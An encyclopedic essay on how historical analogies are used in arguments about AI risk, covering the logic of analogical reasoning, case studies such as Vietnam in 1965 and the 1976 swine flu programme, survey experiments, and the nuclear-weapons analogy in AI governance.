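# Historical Analogies in Arguments about AI Risk: Their Uses and Limits

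## What a historical analogy is and what it does in arguments about AI

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past case and a present one are alike in some respects, they will be alike in another. Such analogies are common in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Writers compare AI with the atomic bomb, electrification and colonial conquest, and they compare the people who want to restrain it with earlier protest movements. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field, so nobody can observe how one behaves or how governments cope with it. Writers therefore look for evidence in events that have already happened.

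Five dangers recur in these arguments. Criminals, terrorists or governments may misuse AI. AI systems may cause accidents their builders did not foresee. Companies or states may neglect safety as they race one another. Whoever controls the strongest systems may gain lasting power over everyone else. And people may lose control to the AI itself, if a capable system pursues unintended goals and its makers cannot stop it. A past case that helps explain racing may be useless for understanding accidents, so it matters which danger a writer has in mind.

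### The argument written out

In everyday use, as History News Network's *How To Interpret Historical Analogies* puts it, a historical analogy is the claim that two events separated by time are similar in essential ways. An argument needs one step more, from likenesses that people already know about to one that they do not:

1. The source case had traits A and B, and outcome O followed.
2. The target case has traits A and B.
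3. So expect O, or something like it, in the target case.

In a historical analogy, the source is the past case and the target is the present or future one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) stresses that the conclusion never follows with certainty, since the predicted outcome may not occur even if the premises are true.

Aristotle gave one of the oldest worked examples of a historical analogy. He imagined someone arguing that Athens should not fight Thebes. The Thebans had fought their neighbours, the Phocians, and that war was an evil to them. Athens and Thebes are also neighbours, so a war between them would be an evil too. Aristotle's analysis is useful because it states the general claim that connects the two cases, that fighting one's neighbours is an evil. Once the claim is stated, anyone can ask whether it is true. The Thebans may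 have suffered because they fought neighbours, or for some reason unrelated to geography, in which case the Athenians have learned very little.

A relevant trait is a feature of the source case that helped to cause its outcome. Only relevant traits support the conclusion, however many other similarities there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Philosophers have looked for a general rule that would sort good analogies from bad by counting similarities and differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this search is futile because what counts as relevant depends on the subject. Anyone who offers a historical analogy therefore has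 to know, or at least have a defensible view about, why the past case turned out as it did.

### Likenesses, differences and features not yet compared

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a simple way to lay out an analogy for inspection. Her simplest example, reproduced in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015), is about someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon.

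| Earth | Moon | Status |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | known likeness |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | known difference |
| humans | ? | not yet compared |

Philosophers call the three rows the positive, negative and neutral analogy, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The conclusion of an analogical argument always comes from the bottom row, the neutral analogy. Hesse set two conditions for moving from the known rows to the unknown one. Within the source, the shared traits must be causally connected with the feature that the argument carries over to the target, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection. The argument about the moon meets neither condition, because the shared trait of roundness does not keep anyone alive, and the moon lacks air, which does. Adding a dozen more similarities between the two bodies would not repair the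 argument.

Hesse also required that source and target share observable properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this condition because many successful analogies in physics rest on shared mathematical structure alone. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves resemble each other. So pointing out that AI looks nothing like the source is a weak objection to a historical analogy. A better objection is that a cause that operated in the source is missing from the target.

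For example, some people argue that developers should publish even AI findings that others could misuse, because disclosing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas examines this comparison with computer security in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). Publication informs attackers and defenders alike in both fields. But disclosure favours defenders in computer security because they can patch the flaw, and AI may lack that advantage. Some of the weaknesses that AI exploits are social, and Maas notes that these can be much harder or costlier to patch. A convincing imitation of a relative's voice, for instance, exploits human trust, which no company can fix with a software update.

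As people learn more, they can move features out of the bottom row and class them as similarities or differences. Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen well. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the features they had not yet compared turned out to be differences. Arguments about superintelligence leave unusually many features in the bottom row, because much of the target does not exist yet.

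### Metaphors, precedents and reference classes

Analogy is easy to confuse with metaphor and framing. On Bartha's account, a metaphor conveys likeness in an evocative and open-ended way, while an analogy lists the similarities explicitly. "AI is an alien mind" is a metaphor, and can't be checked, until somebody spells out which features of an alien are supposed to apply to AI. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features, and some responses to it, stand out over others. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, which is reasonable because he is studying framing.

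Research on metaphors can also show how the public pictures AI, which is a separate question from whether any of the comparisons is sound. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent work, describes a January 2026 study that collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. Respondents came to see AI as warmer, more human and less competent.

Precedent is a legal concept distinct from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the earlier case and the later one are the same, and reasons by analogy when they are only similar. A precedent binds even a judge who thinks the earlier decision was mistaken. By contrast, *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* points out that someone reasoning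 by analogy picks a source from several candidates because it seems to help with the decision at hand. A writer who claims there is "precedent" for an international ban on some kind of AI therefore implies that the past case has an authority it lacks, since an old treaty on another technology doesn't oblige anyone to do anything about AI.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable in order to estimate how likely an outcome is. For example, a forecaster could estimate whether a campaign against AI will succeed by asking what share of past campaigns against technologies achieved a ban. Someone using an analogy could instead argue that one particular campaign won because it had a certain trait, and that the campaign against AI has the same trait. The analogy depends on getting details right that a count of cases mostly leaves out.

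### Fifty-five comparisons and what they do to policy

Maas collected 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI, and sorted them by the aspect of AI they concern:

- essence, or what AI is: a brain, a black box
- operation, or how it works: an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"
- relation, or how people stand towards it: a tool, an animal, a slave
- function, or what people use it for: a weapon, a substitute for labour, the new electricity
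- impact, or its unintended effects: a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe

Only a handful of the 55 analogies refer to a stretch of history, including nuclear weapons, electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Most of the others compare AI with a kind of thing, such as a brain or a tool, which has properties but no outcome. A historical episode has a known outcome, which is probably why historical comparisons tempt people into forecasting.

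Maas argues that comparisons influence policy at five stages. The earliest is innovation itself. When General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, talk of a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the Soviet Union, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines, which held back research on thinking machines; the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The next stage is the study of a technology's effects, where comparisons affect which disciplines take an interest. Legal scholars, for example, engaged more productively with software once they saw code as something like legal text. Comparisons and vivid descriptions also help decide what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries had success against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines,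 but less against "killer robots".

Once policymakers begin working on an issue, the comparison affects which policy tools they choose. Officials who regard AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which Maas thinks is a poor fit because it misses risks that arise during development. The last stage is legislation and the courts. In artists' lawsuits against the makers of image generators, a lot of money depends on which description of these systems a judge finds more natural. The artists have called them collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of that description compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which implies either that copyright law does not cover training or that training is fair use.

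Maas's evidence that comparisons influence policy consists mostly of histories in which a comparison and a policy went together. His best-known example is the American military's habit of calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea and air. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes his argument that the term helped to justify the creation of US Cyber Command. It may have, but generals who already wanted a role in cybersecurity would also have had good reason to adopt the term. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give people the same facts with different comparisons and see whether their decisions change.

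The choice of analogy determines which questions people ask first. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity will ask how quickly it will spread through industry, who will be able to afford it, and whether owners will gain at the expense of workers. Someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will ask which states are ahead, how to prevent a race, and how to stop the technology from spreading. The first person will therefore see rapid, widespread adoption as a success and the second will see it as a failure, before either has examined any facts about AI. Because neither electricity nor a nuclear weapon has goals of its own, both people may overlook the possibility of losing control to the AI itself. Maas recommends asking of any analogy which others were available and which features it hides.

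### Explaining, persuading and predicting

People use analogies for three purposes, and the standard an analogy has to meet depends on the purpose. One is to explain, by offering what *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes as a simple and evocative image of something complex. Calling a language model "autocomplete on steroids" helps a newcomer understand that it produces text by predicting what comes next. The analogy is adequate for this purpose even though a phone's autocomplete differs from a modern AI system in almost every other way.

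An analogy can legitimately persuade people to take an idea seriously. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that this was reason enough to test the hypothesis against the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between calling an idea "plausible" because it deserves investigation and calling it "plausible" because it has some particular degree of probability. It advises against treating these meanings as the same. A single past case can show that a kind of event is possible, and so worth thinking about, without showing that it is likely this time.

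A political argument can easily use an analogy both to rouse listeners and to forecast events. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes how critics of the Trump administration invoked the Munich agreement of 1938, under which Britain and France let Nazi Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. The critics argued that if Washington lets Russia keep eastern Ukraine, Russian promises of peace will prove as unreliable as German ones did. That forecast is only as good as the reasons for thinking that whatever led Hitler to break his word is also present in Moscow.

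Prediction, then, needs close causal likeness, unlike explanation and persuasion. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes because equations of the same form govern both. But Hesse's causal condition may be a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. He had no theory of the mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes his case to suggest that a strong correlation can sometimes replace a known causal link. Franklin's inference could be tested, though, and he ended his list with the words "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run a comparable experiment on the long-term effects of superintelligence, and two or three past episodes don't amount to a correlation.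 Historical predictions about AI therefore have to rest mostly on an understanding of causes.

Maas remarks that an analogy cannot in some sense be wrong, only more tenuous and more or less suited to a purpose. That seems right when an analogy is used to explain something or raise a possibility, but it does not hold for forecasts. If a government plans its schools and safety rules on the expectation that AI will spread at the pace electricity did, that expectation can be wrong.

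## How analogies change decisions

Since the 1970s, security scholars have studied how governments come to rely on mistaken lessons from history. Most of their evidence is about war. A leader deciding whether to fight has poor information, a lot at stake and no exact precedent. An official deciding what to do about advanced AI is in roughly the same position.

### Which cases leaders reach for

The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that beliefs about what history teaches often influence American foreign policymakers, who tend to misapply them. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, summarise his explanation that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it applies. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Harry Truman flew back to Washington thinking, by his own account,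 of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria. In the 1930s the democracies had let aggressors take all three, and a world war had followed. Truman had lived through these cases, but he could have thought of many other invasions, most of which did not lead to a world war.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), tried to identify which past events people use as analogies. He argued that an event influences leaders more if they experienced it themselves, especially early in adult life, if it did their country great good or harm, and if they know few other cases to compare it with. These factors have little to do with whether the event resembles the current one. Jervis also complained that people remember how an event turned out without looking closely at why, so the lessons they draw are superficial and too general. Because they don't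 know which traits of the event are relevant, they match cases by how they look on the surface.

Munich and Vietnam are perhaps the two most influential analogies in American foreign policy since 1945, according to the foreword to a paper by Jeffrey Record. People cite Munich to argue that concessions encourage an aggressor, and Vietnam to argue that intervention in a distant country becomes a trap. Both lessons have been applied broadly. In 1962 General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that refusing to bomb Cuba was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Two years earlier Senator Barry Goldwater had compared the Republican Party's attempt to appeal to liberals to Munich. Historians still disagree about Munich itself, and some think Britain and France were right to postpone the war because Germany was already so strong in 1938.

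### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

It is harder to show that history affects leaders' choices than to show that they talk about it. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong tried to show this effect using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents on the American decisions over Vietnam in 1965.

That year South Vietnam's government was losing to communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers gave him options ranging from withdrawal to a fast and very heavy air war against the North. He took a middle course. In March he began a bombing campaign that escalated slowly, and in July he announced an increase in American troops from 75,000 to 125,000, without calling up the reserves. Khong wanted to explain why the United States intervened and why it intervened in this way.

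On his account, leaders use an analogy for six tasks. It helps them define the situation, judge the stakes, and find a response. It also helps them evaluate possible responses by suggesting how likely each is to succeed, whether it is morally right, and what dangers it carries. Korea was the analogy that mattered most in 1965, and it gave leaders an answer for each task.

| Task | What Korea suggested about Vietnam |
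|---|---|
| define the situation | a communist North is attacking a non-communist South; this is not a civil war |
| judge the stakes | very high, because an unpunished attack invites others |
| find a response | send American forces |
| estimate the chance of success | good, since American forces saved South Korea |
| judge the morality | it is right to defend a victim of aggression |
| identify the dangers | China may enter the war if the United States goes too far in the North |

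The last row explains why officials chose a middle course. In late 1950, after American-led forces had advanced deep into North Korea, China entered the war and drove them back with heavy casualties. Officials who remembered this wanted to rescue South Vietnam without threatening the government in Hanoi so badly that China would step in again. Gradual bombing and troops confined to the South fit that aim better than either a sudden, overwhelming air war or withdrawal. Khong argues that the usual explanations, such as the wish to contain communism, can account for American intervention but explain much less well why it took this form.

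The Munich analogy mainly made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher. Johnson said in 1965 that Americans had learned from Hitler and Munich that "success only feeds the appetite for aggression". In a closed meeting that July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to become ambassador in Saigon, compared reluctance to send troops with the West's indolence at Munich. Such a comparison can convince people that they must act, but it helps them very little in choosing between 100,000 troops and 200,000, or between bombing quickly and bombing slowly.

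George Ball, the under secretary of state, drew the opposite conclusion from Dien Bien Phu, the valley where Vietnamese forces besieged and defeated a French garrison in 1954, ending France's power in Indochina. He used the French experience to argue that the United States would also fail and should cut its losses. He also attacked the Korean analogy. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a fairly stable government to defend and an open invasion across a border to repel, none of which it had in Vietnam. This was the right kind of objection, because at least two of the missing conditions bear on why the rescue of South Korea worked.

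He lost the argument. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote Johnson a memorandum concluding that the French and American cases differed too much for the comparison to be useful. Bundy argued that France had been a colonial power, weak and divided at home, while the United States was neither colonial nor weak. Few of his colleagues examined the Korean analogy as closely as he examined this unwelcome one. Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain the difference, arguing that people choose analogies for their surface likeness, then hold on to them and discount evidence against them.

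### Whether the history comes first

A sceptic could accept all these facts but argue that perhaps leaders decide what they want first, then look for a respectable historical analogy to justify it. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* takes this view of Munich, and attributes the analogy's appeal to the way it legitimised interventions that presidents already wanted. In 1982, the historian Göran Rystad had suggested nearly the opposite: that a "Munich syndrome" left American leaders in the Cold War with very few options they could take seriously.

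Khong chooses between the two views by checking their different implications against the evidence. If officials used historical analogies only to justify decisions to the public, they should cite them in speeches but not in private. Declassified records show that they also discussed them at length in private with colleagues. And if an analogy guides a choice, it should fit the option leaders picked better than the options they rejected, as the Korean War analogy fits gradual escalation.

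The private records are weaker evidence than they seem, because people try to persuade each other in closed meetings too. Lodge was arguing for troops when he mentioned Munich. The man who wanted to leave Vietnam favoured the Dien Bien Phu analogy and the men who wanted to stay favoured Korea, as one would expect if the preference came first. The argument from fit is better, but the analogy is not the only possible explanation for a slow, quiet escalation without a call-up of reserves. That approach also suited Johnson because he had an ambitious domestic programme before Congress in 1965.

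The Vietnam decisions do not settle whether analogies shape leaders' choices or only justify them, and one set of decisions probably never could. Analogies would still matter even if leaders used them only to defend choices they had already made. A leader has to persuade a cabinet, a legislature and voters, and an analogy that persuades them changes what the government does.

### Swine flu in 1976

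The swine flu case is closer to AI risk than Vietnam is, because officials faced a technical danger of unknown probability. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the case in *The Swine Flu Affair* for the federal health department, which had run the programme.

In January 1976 many army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with respiratory illnesses. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died in early February. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in him and in three other recruits. The opening chapter, *The New Flu*, reports that investigators eventually identified thirteen sick men, and that blood samples suggested as many as 500 had caught the virus. Nobody could find human-to-human transmission anywhere else in the world.

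Experts feared a repeat of 1918, when a swine flu virus caused a pandemic that, by the figures officials used in 1976, killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* reports that many scientists thought the Fort Dix virus was a direct descendant of the 1918 virus, so the analogy had some biological basis. The new virus had also passed between people, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. There were known differences too: most of the Fort Dix cases were mild, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. But the conclusion depended on how deadly the new virus was, and no laboratory could yet test for that.

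A second historical argument concerned timing. On 13 February the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was therefore imminent. Two intervals are weak evidence of a pattern, but specialists widely believed that a pandemic was nearly due.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2 and 20 per cent. None of them explicitly equated the virus's ability to spread with the severity of 1918, and Kilbourne expected something fairly mild. The chance of another 1918 is the chance of an epidemic multiplied by the chance that it would be as severe. If both are 2 per cent, the result is 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500.

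The chapter *Cooper Endorses* describes how nobody wrote down the estimated odds, which were lost as the warning passed to more senior officials. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of a pandemic from a virus related to that of 1918. The department's senior staff heard about it on 15 March, and their meeting turned to stories of 1918. Later that morning David Mathews, the department's secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the American death toll of 1918 because the population had doubled. In five days, officials had gone from discussing a small chance of an epidemic of unknown severity to predicting a specific death toll as a certainty.

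Hardly anyone involved had experienced the 1918 pandemic as an adult, but many had heard about it at home. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard ghastly stories from his father, a physician, and he remembered one about troops burying the dead en masse in Hershey, Pennsylvania. His deputy's father had similar stories. Mathews came across a new book on the pandemic, sent copies to colleagues and gave one to President Gerald Ford.

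On 24 March Ford gathered a group of scientists in the Cabinet Room and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Every hand went up. *Ford Announces* reports that one of those present later regretted not saying that the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real. After the meeting, Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he thought one ought to gamble on the side of caution.

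The pandemic never came. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) records that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. That risk would have been small compared with the risk from a pandemic, but by December swine flu still showed no sign of spreading, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. It never recovered, and the next secretary dismissed Sencer.

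It is unclear how much of this was due to the analogy. Sencer and his co-author J. Donald Millar, both insiders, say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that a member of Mathews's staff warned the White House of another 1918. But Sencer had his own reputation to defend, and *The New Flu* notes that a CDC press briefing in February had mentioned 1918. People also had other reasons to support the programme. Cooper wanted to promote preventive medicine. Mathews thought no politician could face voters after ignoring such a warning. One of Ford's advisers thought Sencer's memorandum would leak if the president rejected it. Kilbourne wanted immediate vaccination even though he did not expect another 1918.

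Neustadt and Fineberg think the government would have done something in any case. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they object to how much it did at once. Manufacturers had to know within a couple of weeks whether to make the vaccine, because they needed a new supply of eggs to grow it in. The decision to inject the whole population could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had asked in effect what evidence would make the government change course, and got no answer. Officials who were picturing the dead of 1918 saw no reason to separate the two decisions.

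The decision to make the vaccine still looks defensible. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and the programme's $137 million budget was cheap insurance against even a 2 per cent chance of a serious pandemic. The memory of 1918 gave officials a vivid idea of how bad a pandemic could get, but several of them treated it as information about how likely such a pandemic was. People can make the same mistake when they compare AI with the atomic bomb or colonial conquest.

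### Experiments on war

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can give people the same facts with different comparisons. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich did this in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981). He asked students of international conflict to advise on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with trivial reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a meeting in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state. The crisis was otherwise the same. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. The name of a conference room has no bearing on whether intervention will work, so this is good evidence for May and Jervis's claim about surface likeness, at least among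 students with no stake in the outcome.

Blair and colleagues tested open appeals to history, the kind politicians make, in three experiments on 4,444 American adults. Each participant read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Half of the participants also read that he had justified it by citing Munich. In other scenarios, the president cited the Cuban missile crisis to justify blockading a Chinese base in Panama, or the Bosnian War to justify intervening to stop mass killing in Myanmar. On average, the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who read the historical comparison. The comparison increased support among both Democrats and Republicans, and among both hawks and doves.

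To have an effect, the comparison had to support the policy directly. In a scenario about a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, the president ordered a limited strike and cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he was not trying to overthrow the government. Neither comparison had a statistically significant effect, probably because an argument against overthrowing the government is only a weak argument for a limited strike. The researchers had also expected reminders of past failures to persuade people more than reminders of past successes, but found no evidence that they did.

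Their results also suggest that such appeals work partly by making the speaker look well informed. The comparisons made people somewhat more confident that the policy would succeed (by 7.8 points) and that its benefits would exceed its costs (by 5.8 points). The largest effect, 14.2 points, was on opinions of the president, whom people saw as more competent, more intelligent and better informed about history.

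In the first two experiments, the president gave no reason when he didn't use the analogy, so any reason might have helped. The third experiment tested this. Some participants read that the president had a gut feeling that China had expansionist aims, and others read that experts at the Defense and State Departments had concluded the same. The Munich analogy was more persuasive than the gut feeling. It was no more persuasive than the experts' conclusion, although with fewer than 400 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small difference. This counts against the idea that history has a special power to persuade the public.

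### Generations and parties

The Gulf War let researchers study which analogies people choose for themselves, something that experiments with assigned comparisons cannot show. The debate over whether to fight Iraq was largely about whether the situation was more like the Second World War or more like Vietnam. For *Historical Analogies, Generational Effects, and Attitudes Toward War* (1992), Schuman and Rieger surveyed random samples of American adults by telephone to test the sociologist Karl Mannheim's theory that the events of people's youth shape their outlook for life. People's generation affected which comparison they preferred, but it is less clear whether it affected their support for war. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, a later review of nine American surveys, calls the evidence on attitudes to the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq "mixed".

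During the Iraq War, Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, asked about 4,000 people in five states whether Iraq was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. Of those who chose, 66 per cent said Vietnam and 34 per cent the Second World War. People old enough to remember Vietnam chose it more often than younger people in the same party. Among Republicans, 48 per cent of those who had been between 12 and 29 in 1968 chose Vietnam, against 35 per cent of those who were younger or not yet born. This supports Jervis's claim about personal experience. But people who had already been over 29 in 1968 were about as likely to choose Vietnam as those who had been between 12 and 29, which does not support Jervis's and Mannheim's claim that early adulthood is especially important.

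Party mattered far more than age. Among Democrats, 84 per cent chose Vietnam, compared with 41 per cent of Republicans, while generations within the same party differed by about 10 points. The war was started by a Republican president, George W. Bush, so most of the difference seems to fit the sceptic's view that people already know what they think of a war and pick an analogy to match. But experience still shifted the choice among people of the same party, which is hard to explain if analogies only justify views people already hold. Both processes seem to operate, and the sceptic's had the larger effect among ordinary Americans judging Iraq.

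### Experiments on AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI arms race. All the participants read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning such a race. Three groups then each read a short news article. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, one article quoted a senior national security official on the need to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All the participants then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

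Most of the articles had little effect, but the one with Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The article with Hawking's appeal contained the same warning and had no such effect, so it is hard to say what in the Musk article changed people's views. With three articles and two questions, the study tested six possible effects, and one clear result out of six is weak evidence. Many participants also saw no conflict between the policies, since agreement with one had almost no correlation with agreement with the other.

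The experiment has a more basic limit as a study of analogies. "Arms race" is itself a comparison with the past, and everyone read it, including the people who saw no article. Zhang and Dafoe could therefore measure what a warning adds once people already think of AI as an arms race, but not the effect of the phrase itself. Public opinion has also changed since the survey in June 2018, when Americans rated AI research in the United States and China about equally, leaning slightly towards China. By July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), those who thought China was more advanced outnumbered those who said the United States by three to one, though many people were unsure. In the same survey, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. People who believe their country is behind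 might well be more resistant to a warning about racing.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a more recent online experiment on two accounts of AI, as a help to the environment and as a drain on energy. Like the earlier experiment, it studied framing and did not compare AI with a past episode. Neither experiment can therefore show whether comparing AI to the atomic bomb leads people to want different laws than comparing it to electricity does, or whether officials respond as the public does.

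A direct test of AI analogies could reuse the Taiwan design. Researchers would describe one policy, such as a licence for training the largest models, and vary only whether the speaker defends it with nuclear history, the history of electricity, expert opinion or no argument. The average effect of seven points in the foreign policy experiments may not predict the results, because very few people already have an opinion about electrification, the way most do about Hitler.

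## Nuclear weapons as an analogue for advanced AI

People compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons more often than with any other past technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk said that AI posed a higher risk than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an AI agency modelled on the one that regulates American nuclear power stations.

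People who want to build advanced AI faster also compare it to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". These advocates of speed focus on which country got the bomb first, rather than on the arms race that followed, which concerns advocates of restraint.

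### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history or nuclear policy for lessons about governing AI. She searched two databases of scholarly publications, an archive of preprints and the open web for texts in English, using terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" together with "artificial intelligence". She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. A work counted only if it was mainly about AI, engaged with an actual nuclear case or theory, and recommended something. She sorted the 43 into four problem areas:

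- early development: what scientists and governments did between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first plans for international control
- international security: arms races, deterrence and control over scarce inputs
- international institutions and agreements: the IAEA and the arms control treaties
- domestic safety regulation: oversight, liability and the reporting of accidents

"The nuclear analogy" is several analogies with different source cases. Works on domestic regulation mostly study nuclear power, along with aviation, medicines and finance. Wasil and colleagues (2024), for example, recommend "affirmative safety", which requires developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. This recommendation does not depend on a comparison with nuclear weapons, so showing that AI is nothing like them is not an argument against it.

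Critics usually object that nuclear weapons and AI differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison do not require the two to be closely alike. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy to describe rivalry over AI, collect warnings about what will not work, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to make equally radical plans for AI respectable.

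Her selection rules make this answer more likely. Someone who thinks nuclear history has no lessons for AI is unlikely to study a nuclear case and draw a recommendation from it, so most of her sample had probably already found the comparison useful. A use of the analogy can also be popular without being informative about AI.

The borrowed concepts supply only ideas. Stafford and colleagues (2022), for example, modelled an AI race by combining features of a patent race with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched. These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not depend on how the Cold War went.

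The radical plans show that a leading power can offer to hand its most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, as the American government did in 1946. Its rivals did not accept that offer, so the plans are not evidence that rivals are likely to accept one.

Warnings are different because they are forecasts. Hatz argues that differences between the technologies make the warnings informative, which is only partly right. Suppose that inspectors can police uranium because it is a physical substance they can count and weigh. They can't do this with software, so their success with uranium is no reason to expect success with AI. But inspecting AI might still work by some other method. And when a writer warns that a plan that failed in the 1940s would fail again, differences between the technologies don't support the warning. The writer has to show that whatever made the plan fail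 then is also present now.

### Secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example of a scientist who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted in time. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he had patented the nuclear chain reaction by 1934 and anticipated its use in explosives. Patents normally make inventions public, so he offered his to the British War Office on the understanding that it would stay secret, and the War Office had accepted it by 1936. After chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research on it secret.

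The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, checked whether the story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces the resulting study, Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. According to Hatz's summary, Grace found that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success. His campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of the possible consequences of their research. The essay *Are you really in a race?* is more critical of him. Szilard also pressed for an American bomb because he believed that Germany was racing to build one, but Germany decided against any such effort in 1942.

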